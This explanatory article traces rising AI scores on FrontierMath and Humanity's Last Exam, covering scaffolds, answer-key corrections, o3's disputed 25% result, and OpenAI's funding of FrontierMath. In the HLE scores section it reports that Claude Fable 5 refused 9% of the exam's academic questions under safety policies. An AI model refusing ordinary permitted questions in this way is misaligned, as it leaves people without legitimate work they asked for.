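# How reasoning models raised scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

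## The two tests, reasoning models and the rise in scores

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, presented FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test of mathematics at and near the research level. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released HLE in January 2025 as a broad examination across academic subjects. The two organizations and the HLE Contributors Consortium point out in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that leading models already answered more than 90% of the questions in older tests such as Massive Multitask Language Understanding. Those tests could therefore no longer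 rank the strongest models.

At first, every model scored under 2% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's launch paper, and under 10% on HLE, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The top score on Scale AI's HLE leaderboard was 54.8% on 24 November 2026. The testers meanwhile changed the problems, the limits on how much a model may write, and the software around the model, so two scores under the same test name do not always measure the same thing.

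### FrontierMath

Mathematicians write and vet FrontierMath's original problems. These cover most major branches of mathematics, from computation-heavy number theory and real analysis to algebraic geometry and category theory. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take several days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging in difficulty from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics.

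The first version of FrontierMath (v1) had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI published ten problems from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4 as samples, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports scores on the remaining 290 and 48. A second version (v2) replaced v1 on 12 June 2026 because 42% of the problems contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across all tiers, which leaves 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, or 285 and 41 without the public samples. One problem therefore counts for about a third of a percentage point on Tiers 1–3 but more than two points on Tier 4. A six-point rise on Tier 4 can mean three more correct answers.

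Epoch AI keeps the FrontierMath problems unpublished so that they and their solutions cannot appear in a model's training text. But OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark's development, has exclusive access to part of it.

For each problem, the model receives the statement and the type of answer it must give. It can write out its reasoning and send Python code to a tool, which runs the code for up to 30 seconds and returns any printed output. The tool keeps nothing between calls, so the model must define its variables and import its libraries each time. The available libraries include SymPy, which handles exact symbolic expressions, and others for graphs, finite fields and high-precision arithmetic. Everything the model reads and writes counts toward a limit of 1,000,000 tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. If the model reaches 660,000 tokens without submitting an answer,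 it must submit one in its next message.

The submission is a Python function named answer() that takes no input and returns the result, often an integer or a SymPy object. The grading software runs the function and compares the result with the stored answer. A match earns one point and anything else earns zero, even if the only mistake is a slip in the last line of a sound derivation. The prompt also asks the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation doesn't affect the score, so a correct result from a faulty argument still earns full credit.

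Lucky guesses are unlikely to affect scores much, because many of the answers are large or intricate. One of the public samples had a misprint for a time, and several models found the correct answer to the misprinted version, 281,718,171,540. The Python tool affects what a score means more than guessing does. Our World in Data, which republishes the results, describes them as a measure of mathematical ability with computational tools, which is a different skill from pen-and-paper reasoning. A model that can reduce a problem to a search over a million cases can run that search in Python.

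### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced HLE and listed the people who wrote its questions as co-authors. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries took part, most of them professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. As incentives, the organizers offered co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool, paying $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They kept only questions that several leading models of the time had failed, and experts then reviewed those in two rounds.

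Mathematics accounts for 41% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), biology and medicine for 11%, and computer science and AI for 10%. Physics, the humanities and social sciences combined, and a mixed remainder account for 9% each, chemistry for 7%, and engineering for 4%. About 14% of the questions include an image that the model must read, which leaves about 2,150 for testing text-only models. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, another requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and a third is about random walks on graphs. Unlike FrontierMath, HLE tests rare knowledge as well as long derivations, so a model can improve its score by knowing more.

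About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options. The rest require a short exact answer. The same quantity can be written as a fraction or a decimal, so comparing characters would reject some correct answers. The organizers therefore use another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the judge. It extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the answer key. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the leaderboard page of Scale AI's research arm, warns that a different judge or judging prompt can shift results slightly on edge cases, such as how much precision is enough.

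On HLE, models must also state their confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%. The calibration error measures the typical gap between that confidence and the share of answers that are right. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model without reasoning training, had an error of 89 points, which means it almost always gave wrong answers with near-total confidence. The error for GPT-5 in 2025 was 50 points.

The 2,500 questions and their answers are public. The organizers also keep a private set to check whether models are overfitted to the public one, but Scale Labs publishes no scores on it. The public set has been in its current form since 3 April 2025, after the organizers removed errors that readers reported and questions that were easy to answer with a web search. Scores from the first weeks of 2025 are for the earlier set, but Scale Labs found that models performed similarly on both.

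### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of its training. The developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text, including mathematics, but it has had no particular practice in working on a problem until it gets the right answer.

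In reasoning training, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, has it write many attempts at each, and adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of text that ended in a correct answer more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for outcomes instead of from examples to copy. Over many rounds, the model learns to write long chains of intermediate steps, with checks and restarts, before it gives an answer. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was one of the first.

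The difference shows even in an easy problem, such as counting the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by none of 2, 3 and 5. A model that answers directly must produce the number in its first few tokens, though it may still come close with an estimate. Half of all whole numbers are odd, two thirds of those are not divisible by 3, and four fifths of those are not divisible by 5. This gives 1,000 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5, or about 266.7, which rounds to 267. The correct count is 266, so the estimate earns no credit under all-or-nothing scoring.

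To count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, a reasoning model writes out each step. There are 500 multiples of 2, 333 of 3 and 200 of 5, which makes 1,033. That total counts some numbers more than once, so the model subtracts the multiples of 6, 10 and 15 (166, 100 and 66) and gets 701. This removes the 33 multiples of 30 entirely, so the model adds them back and gets 734, which leaves 266 numbers. In a longer chain of reasoning, the model might then check the result another way. Every block of 30 consecutive numbers contains 8 that qualify, so the 33 blocks up to 990 contain 264. Only 991 and 997 qualify among the last ten numbers, which again gives 266. On a FrontierMath problem, the model has to work this carefully through a far longer derivation, where one early mistake invalidates everything after it.

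All this writing takes computation, because the model must run once for every token. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer questions, as opposed to training the model. A developer or tester can raise it by letting the model write longer chains or attempt the problem several times. The HLE Contributors Consortium grouped several reasoning models' responses on HLE by length and found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling in the number of tokens, up to about 16,000, and fell beyond that. This fits the idea that longer reasoning helps up to a point, but the responses compared were to different questions, and the hardest questions probably draw the longest responses. Part of the fall may therefore be due to harder questions rather than longer reasoning.

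The scaffold is the software around the model during a test. It includes the prompt, the limits, the way to submit an answer, and the tools, which are programs the model can call while it works. Epoch AI's standard scaffold for FrontierMath offers Python but no web search, though the rules allow search because the problems are private and reading mathematical papers is fair. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison from October 2025, includes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one in OpenAI's web application with search and code execution and one on the standard scaffold. The model solved six of the 48 problems in each run and eight in total, with four solved both times. Part of the difference between the runs is chance and part may come from the tools, but a single pair of runs is not enough to separate the two.

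### The scores on FrontierMath

The following table gives the best-known results and the conditions under which they were obtained. The GPT-5.4 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and those for mid-2026 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported the GPT-6 Astra result in September 2026. Each ± figure is one standard error, so the true value could easily differ from the reported score by twice that amount.

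| Date | Model | Problems | Score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Best model at launch | Original set, before Tier 4 existed | under 2% | Preliminary test code, different from the later scaffold | Epoch AI's launch paper |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | Tier 4, v1 | 2% ± 2 | At most 128,000 output tokens per request; connection errors on 8 of 48 problems | Epoch AI |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Tiers 1–3, v1 | 25% | Token budget of 100,000 | Epoch AI, August 2025 |
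| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4, v1 | 13% | Standard scaffold; before the larger budget and the re-grading of January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Tiers 1–3, v1 | 38% ± 3 | Token budget of 1,000,000; 10 of 290 problems counted as wrong after connection errors | Epoch AI |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Tier 4, v1 | 19% ± 6 | As above, with 3 of 48 problems counted as wrong | Epoch AI |
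| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3, v1 | 50% | Epoch AI tested it before its public release | Epoch AI |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4, v1 | 38% | As above; after the re-grading | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | Tier 4, very probably v2 | about 75% | Standard scaffold, maximum reasoning effort | The Decoder |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Tier 4, very probably v2 | about 88% | As above | The Decoder |
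| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4, v2 | 97.6% | 41 private problems | QbitAI |

The scores in these rows are not strictly comparable. The launch figure came from different code and an earlier collection of problems. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro faced the same 290 problems, but Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold between their two runs, on 13 November 2025, because models were hitting the old limit increasingly often. Some of the 13-point difference between them could therefore come from the larger budget. For this reason, Epoch AI re-ran a selection of strong models under the new budget.

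In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one in the grading software and one in a problem statement. It re-graded old answers to the first problem and re-ran the second on every model that had scored above 10%. GPT-5 Pro had solved the first, so its score of 13% was too low. Together, the two problems account for four percentage points on the 48-problem set, about a third of GPT-5 Pro's score at the time.

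The largest break in the score record is the correction of June 2026. The Decoder compares Claude Fable 5's result with a score below 10% for its predecessor Opus 4.5 in early 2026, when only v1 existed. The newer figures are almost certainly from v2, because errors had affected 19 of v1's 50 Tier 4 problems, and a model could hardly have reached 75%, let alone 88%, against such a faulty answer key. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 therefore reflects both better mathematics and a better answer key.

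Connection failures can also lower scores. Testers reach a model over a network, on its developer's servers, and if repeated requests fail, the problem counts as wrong. An early run of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% on Tiers 1–3, but 21 of the 290 problems were marked wrong for this reason, which could have lowered its score by up to about seven percentage points.

The comparisons that remain valid cover shorter periods. On v1 with the larger budget, the best score on Tiers 1–3 rose from Gemini 3 Pro's 38% to GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% in about four months. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had solved all ten of the problems it lost to connection errors, a gap of nine points would remain. On Tier 4, the rise from 19% to 38% amounts to nine problems, and the standard errors are six or seven points. One of the Tier 4 problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved had never been solved by a model before. In a preliminary analysis,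 Epoch AI found that the model seemed to have located a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. By then, across all of Epoch AI's runs, models had solved 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems at least once.

On v2, scores rose from about 75% to about 88% and then to 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems. According to QbitAI, Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

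### The scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Here the ± gives a 95% confidence interval, about twice as wide as a standard error. The figures up to GPT-5 come from the HLE Contributors Consortium. University of Sydney (2026) gives the leading score of January 2026, and *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online encyclopedia entry that reproduced Scale's table on 1 May 2026, gives the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The numbers for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of spring 2026, come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's report. The August 2026 figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The company works mainly with text and tests image input separately, so its result belongs with those for the text-only subset.

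| Date | Model | Questions | Tools | Score | Judge and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | GPT-4o | Full set | None | 2.7% ± 0.6 | o3-mini | HLE Contributors Consortium |
| Apr 2025 | o1 | Full set | None | 8.0% ± 1.1 | o3-mini | HLE Contributors Consortium |
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Text-only subset | None | 8.5% ± 1.2 | o3-mini | HLE Contributors Consortium |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full set | None | 21.6% ± 1.6 | o3-mini; model newer than the public questions | HLE Contributors Consortium |
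| 2025 | GPT-5 | Full set | None | 25.3% ± 1.7 | As above | HLE Contributors Consortium |
| Jan 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Full set | None | 38.3% | Public leaderboard | University of Sydney |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full set | None | 46.4% ± 2.0 | o3-mini | *Humanity's Last Exam* |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Full set | None | 56.8% | The developer's own test; Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | *Humanity’s Last Exam* |
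| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Full set | Search and code | 64.7% | As above; up to 3,000,000 tokens | *Humanity’s Last Exam* |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Text | None | 55.5% | Another model answers the questions it refuses | Artificial Analysis |
| 24 Nov 2026 | Leaderboard's best entry | Full set | None | 54.8% ± 1.9 | o3-mini | Scale Labs |
| 24 Nov 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Full set | None | 46.1% ± 2.0 | o3-mini; very high reasoning effort | Scale Labs |

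Little can be concluded from the lowest scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the test, so a model that picked at random among five options would score almost 5% from those questions alone. GPT-4o scored lower than this. The HLE Contributors Consortium cautions against treating small changes near zero as progress, because the organizers selected questions that models had failed and some of the remaining accuracy was noise. The difference between o1 and GPT-4o is larger than the error margins. Scale Labs noted that models which reason before answering tended to do better on an earlier version of the test, but all of those scores were still low.

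The rise from o1's 8.0% to GPT-5's 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is far outside the margins of error. Both models answered the same set of questions, under the same judge and without tools. The only condition that changed was that the questions and answers had become public by the time of GPT-5, which is why the consortium lists models released after HLE separately.

Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools, higher than anything on Scale's leaderboard seven months later, but Anthropic ran the test itself and used one of its own models as judge. With tools, the model scored 64.7%. It could search the web, fetch pages and run code, and software condensed its working text every 50,000 tokens so that it could continue up to 3,000,000 tokens. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss HLE, had a second model check the transcripts for answers that came from such pages, and counted confirmed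 cases as wrong. The 7.9-point difference is the closest measure in the table of the effect of tools, although the setting with tools also allowed much more text.

Claude Fable 5 declined 9% of the HLE questions under Anthropic's safety policies, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered them instead, so the resulting score reflects both models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, deeplearning.ai's account of independent tests, reports that the combination scored 53% in Artificial Analysis's test. A copy of Artificial Analysis's own table from August 2026 lists 55.5%. Fable 5's standing dropped significantly where other testers counted refusals as failures.

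### Both tests at the end of 2026

FrontierMath's hardest tier has little left to measure. HLE still separates models, because the best entry on Scale's leaderboard misses almost half of the questions and the next entry is eight points behind. But the organizations that maintain and report HLE have begun to prepare successors. On 17 September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continuously revised offshoot of HLE with corrections from outside experts and harder questions from the private set in place of some easy ones. Scale Labs describes it as a test for researchers to move to once models reach the original's noise ceiling, the score at which the remaining failures come mostly from faulty questions and answer keys.

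By late October Artificial Analysis had moved HLE to the list of legacy evaluations in its *Intelligence Benchmarking* and replaced it in its overall index with HLE-Diamond. The new test has 1,000 questions to be answered without tools, half for reasoning and half for knowledge. Developers are also moving to other benchmarks in their publicity. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's graphs for the launch of GPT-6.2 in November 2026, and neither FrontierMath nor the original HLE is among them. The list includes HLE only indirectly, through the Artificial Analysis index, in which HLE-Diamond has a 10% weight.

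### Possible causes of the rise

The models in the two tables differ from one another in several respects at once, and the causes also interact. A larger token budget, for example, does little for a model that has never learned to use one. Seven explanations are on offer, and each predicts something that a well-chosen comparison can check:

- Reasoning training made models better at problems they already had the knowledge to solve. If so, two models with the same pre-training should score very differently when only one has gone through it.
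- Developers put more computation into training, and the newer models would have scored higher even with the older methods.
- Models wrote longer chains of reasoning for each problem, or made more attempts. The scores of a fixed model should then climb with its token budget.
- Web search and code execution did part of the work, as the two results for Claude Mythos Preview suggest.
- Developers had seen the questions. OpenAI has access to much of FrontierMath, and anyone can download HLE with its answers.
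- The organizers of HLE selected questions that the models of 2024 failed, which pushed those models' scores toward zero and made any later model look better by comparison.
- Wrong answer keys marked correct solutions as failures, so that scores jumped when Epoch AI repaired the keys, with no change in the models.

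## OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, 25% announced and about 10% measured

In December 2024, a month after Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of 25.2% on 180 of the problems, according to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*. *Punctuated equilibria*, by noeticengines, gives the previous best as 2%. Outsiders could not yet use o3. When OpenAI released it in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%. The first large increase in FrontierMath scores was therefore roughly twelvefold by OpenAI's figure and fivefold by Epoch AI's.

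### The announcement and the independent test

Two months before the announcement, the Fields medalists Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao expected slow progress on the problems. Gowers thought that solving even one was well beyond the models of the day, and Tao predicted that they would "resist AIs for several years at least". In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Matolcsi (2025) recalls asking Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, for his view the day after the news. Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

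Matolcsi, a former IMO silver medallist, later decided that both of them had read too much into the score. By then he had access to o3-mini, a smaller model related to o3 with similar published results, and he tested it on problems from KöMaL, a monthly Hungarian school competition. It solved about 40% of the second-hardest kind and very few of the hardest. He judged this to be the level of the country's best eighth-grader. His main explanation is that problems with a short final answer, like FrontierMath's, can often be solved by long calculation with known techniques, while olympiad proofs more often need a new idea. So the 25% score could be accurate and still be a poor measure of how well o3 writes proofs.

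Epoch AI published its results for the released o3 on 18 April 2025. In *OpenAI's o3*, Crouse (2025) places o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI released alongside o3, first with 15% to 19%, followed by o3-mini and then o3. Scientific American puts o4-mini at around 20%. About three problems separated o3-mini from o3, too few to rank them, but o4-mini solved some 14 to 26 more problems than o3.

OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results had already differed for o3-mini. When the model was released on 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that it solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool, and called the numbers provisional. Glazer wrote in a comment on Matolcsi's post that Epoch AI measured 11%. In the same discussion, a mathematician who had contributed problems complained that it was hard to find out how well a given model does on FrontierMath.

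| Model | Tester | Problems | Conditions | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, before release | OpenAI, Dec 2024 | 180 | High test-time compute | 25.2% | systems-analysis.ru |
| o3, released | Epoch AI, Apr 2025 | 290 | Epoch AI's scaffold, with Python | about 10% | Crouse |
| o3-mini, high effort | OpenAI, Jan 2025 | probably the same 180 | OpenAI's scaffold, with Python | over 32% | OpenAI |
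| o3-mini, high effort | Epoch AI, early 2025 | 290 | Epoch AI's scaffold, with Python | 11% | Glazer |

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs. It says the scores may differ because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems. For o3, OpenAI gave a fourth reason, that the model had changed.

### A different model under the same name

The evidence that o3 changed before its release comes from another benchmark, ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The non-profit behind it tested o3 before and after release. ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the December one. OpenAI had adapted the released model to chat and other products and added image input. On the first version of the puzzles, the December model scored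 76% with limited computation and 88% without the limit. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

That drop probably overstates the loss in general ability, because OpenAI said that the December model's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas it did not train the released model directly on the puzzles. The two models' effort settings also don't correspond. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimized the released o3 more for speed and real-world use, which may lower benchmark scores. Although the change of model is documented, any estimate of its effect on the FrontierMath score is a guess.

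The difference between the December and April models may explain little of the gap. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's December chart contained two scores for o3, and that the lower one matched Epoch AI's 10%. Glazer says the o3-mini announcement also gave two scores, one of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. If the lower o3 score came from an ordinary run of the December model, it and the April model were about equally good at FrontierMath under ordinary conditions, and most of the gap came from how OpenAI ran the test.

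The o3-mini case supports the same conclusion. OpenAI published the model's 32% score when it released the model, so there was no four-month interval in which the model could change. The contributor who complained about the gap suspected that OpenAI had tested a better internal version, but offered no evidence beyond Glazer's remark that the public had no way to reach that score.

### More computation and another scaffold

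Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 achieved over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI also told the ARC Prize Foundation that the released o3 had less computation available than the December model. The number of tokens or attempts behind the 25% is not on record.

OpenAI sent Epoch AI some of o3-mini's reasoning. Glazer found the text from the high-scoring run extremely long. The model challenged its own reasoning, caught many of its errors and backtracked until it found an approach it was confident in. Matolcsi had doubted that extra time would help, since the models he tried seemed to repeat themselves without making progress, but he amended his post after reading Glazer's account.

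For *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) had fourteen mathematicians read 29 of these reasoning texts, 13 of which ended in a correct answer. About three quarters contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas. Room for checking is valuable because a model that must answer early has no chance to find such errors. But some of the length was wasted, because in places the model repeatedly said it had finished, then expressed doubt and redid the arithmetic. The mathematicians also saw only problems that OpenAI had shared, so 13 out of 29 is not an estimate of the overall score.

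Extra computation can also be used for a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question many times and the tester counts only the most common answer. Suppose a model finds the right number in 30% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are all different. A single attempt usually fails, but among 64 attempts about 19 agree on the right number, so the vote succeeds. In the o3-mini announcement, OpenAI used a vote of 64 for part of its chart on a school competition. Glazer lists voting as one possible reason for the higher FrontierMath scores, though this remains a guess. Voting doesn't explain o3-mini's 32% well, since OpenAI described that as a first-attempt score. According to Matolcsi, o3-mini reached only 20% with eight tries, apparently without the Python tool.

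Ho and colleagues confirm that OpenAI ran o3-mini with its own scaffold, and that Epoch AI has neither the code nor the tools from that run. If OpenAI's scaffold was better, the reason is unknown. Access to Python cannot fully explain the difference, because Epoch AI's scaffold also provides it. Epoch AI's limits on each calculation could matter more, and in early 2025 Epoch AI still used the smaller token budget.

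Results from other tests show that instructions and software alone can change a score substantially. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that when MathArena, an independent project that tests models on mathematics competitions, ran xAI's Grok 4 on the 2025 IMO, many of the model's responses were bare answers with no proof. With a short prompt that xAI had used in training, Grok 4 wrote longer solutions, and its score rose from 12% to 21%. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, claimed a far larger effect for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He said he used only prompts and a scaffold to get the released model to match the 83% that OpenAI and Google had announced for unreleased systems. Epoch AI had not checked the claim in depth but found it plausible.

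### A different set of problems

OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed on 26 November 2024, and Epoch AI used the 290 private problems from the set it completed on 28 February 2025. It is unclear how much this difference affected the scores.

A total score depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. A model that solves 40% of Tier 1, 5% of Tier 2 and nothing in Tier 3 would solve 10 of 100 problems (8 + 2 + 0) if they were split 20/40/40 between the tiers, which systems-analysis.ru gives as the original target. If they were split 40/40/20, the same model would solve 18 (16 + 2 + 0).

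Glazer said that about a quarter of the FrontierMath problems were olympiad-style, so a model could score close to 25% without solving any research-style problems. Epoch AI did find that o3-mini at medium effort solved Tier 1 problems much more often than those in Tiers 2 and 3. But OpenAI reported that the same model at high effort solved more than 28% of the problems in Tier 3, the hardest tier, and 32% overall. If those figures are right, the mix of problems hardly affected the score in OpenAI's run, because the model would have scored about 28% on Tier 3 problems alone.

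When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, it also planned to keep the distribution of difficulty the same as it added problems. Even if that plan failed, the choice of problems can explain only part of the gap between o3's two scores. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. If the older 180 problems all stayed in the collection and included all 29 that the released o3 solved, it would have scored 29 out of 180 on them, or 16%. Adding the ten public samples, and assuming that o3 solved all of them, raises this to 39 out of 180, or 22%, which is still below 25%. The same reasoning gives o3-mini at most 23%, far below 32%.

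### What chance can explain

Even with identical settings, a score varies with the particular problems on the test. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share p of correct answers on n problems, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n:

- For 25% on 180 problems, √(0.25 × 0.75 / 180) is about 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.
- For 10% on 290 problems, √(0.10 × 0.90 / 290) is about 0.018, or 1.8 points.

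The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is four times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 cases. For o3-mini, the 21-point gap is more than five times its standard error. These calculations treat the two sets of problems as separate samples, but the sets very probably overlap. That makes chance an even weaker explanation, because a lucky selection of easy problems would have raised both scores.

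A single run on 180 problems cannot produce a score of 25.2%, since 45 correct answers would be 25.0% and 46 would be 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or tested o3 on a slightly different number of problems.

Chance and the choice of problems had too little effect to explain the gap, so differences in computation and scaffold remain the most likely causes. For o3, the change of model may also have contributed. No published run separates these effects, which would require testing the December model on Epoch AI's scaffold or the released model on OpenAI's.

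### Failed requests and other run conditions

Other models' scores have moved for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In an early run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, requests failed on 21 of the 290 problems, and Epoch AI counted those problems as wrong after retrying each request at least ten times. The model scored 10% on the full set and 10.8% on the 269 problems it completed. A later run had no such failures, and Epoch AI removed the old entry.

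Grok 4's 2% on Tier 4 is less certain, because it represents one solved problem and connection errors affected eight of the 48. The evaluation was urgent, so Epoch AI scored these eight without retrying them, and most counted as wrong. If Grok 4 would have solved all eight, its score could have been as high as 19%. A more realistic estimate excludes them, which gives one out of 40, or 2.5%. xAI paid for the evaluation and had recommended the cap on output length used in this run.

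These estimates assume that requests fail at random, but ARC Prize Foundation's test of o3 suggests that they do not. At high reasoning effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It scored 82% if the tester ignores the missing answers and about 30% if the tester counts them as wrong. Answers that came back early were more often correct, and the puzzles without answers were mostly ones on which weaker settings did poorly. The foundation therefore left the run off its leaderboard. If FrontierMath requests fail in the same way, most of the 21 problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost to failed requests were hard, and the failures lowered its score only slightly.

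Epoch AI handled failed requests better for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that it ran through an outside hosting company with a high error rate. It drew 100 of the 290 problems at random and repeated every failed request until it got a response. This removes the bias, but the smaller sample makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large. Failed requests don't explain o3's lower score, since Epoch AI lists none for that model. They could have reduced the score from 25% to 10% only by affecting about 44 problems that o3 would otherwise have solved.

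### Scores from the developer

Developers still publish most of the first scores for new models, and these scores can change quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra from 3 and 4 September 2026. On one evaluation, the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and then rose to 83%. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between draft and final version are normal.

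For competitions with written proofs, Epoch AI wants outside graders who use a fixed scheme and do not know which model wrote which solution. Companies that grade their own models could at least publish the scheme in advance and the solutions afterwards. FrontierMath avoids lenient grading because software checks the answers. But the problems are private, so the public cannot read what the model wrote or judge how much the extra computation helped. OpenAI also owns the 300 problems it commissioned, and Epoch AI needs its written permission to share them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Glazer came to doubt that the secrecy was worth the trouble. For future projects, he suggested collecting about 30 new problems a month, testing all the models on them at once, and then publishing them.

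## OpenAI's access to FrontierMath and the problems kept from it

OpenAI could run its own test of o3 on FrontierMath because it had paid for the problems and had copies of them and their solutions. Epoch AI's result of about 10% raised doubts about the conditions under which OpenAI got 25%, but did not show whether OpenAI's models do well partly because OpenAI has seen the test. That question also applies to every later OpenAI score, and Epoch AI can answer part of it because it keeps some of the problems and solutions from OpenAI.

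### The commission and the late disclosure

In its January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to supply money and technical expertise. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. OpenAI owns the 300 problems, but Epoch AI can still test any company's models on them and publish the results.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to email the problems or write them up in shared online editors. Most apparently believed that nobody outside Epoch AI would have the problems. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI. The fifth, posted on 20 December 2024 about seven hours before OpenAI presented o3, thanked the company for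 its support but didn't mention its access to the problems.

The dispute began a month later with *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a contractor who wrote under the name Meemi. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized. He explained in a reply to the post that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told some contributors that an AI company was paying, but not which one, and many had heard nothing about industry money. Epoch AI later admitted in a clarification that the contract had never prevented it from telling all of them that an AI company was paying.

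This mattered to contributors for reasons besides the accuracy of the scores. Some had probably hoped that the benchmark would warn of dangerous capabilities, and didn't want to help a developer build them. Meemi also pointed out that people often accept lower pay from a non-profit than they would from OpenAI. Some people on social media worried that the secrecy would damage FrontierMath's reputation as an objective test, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

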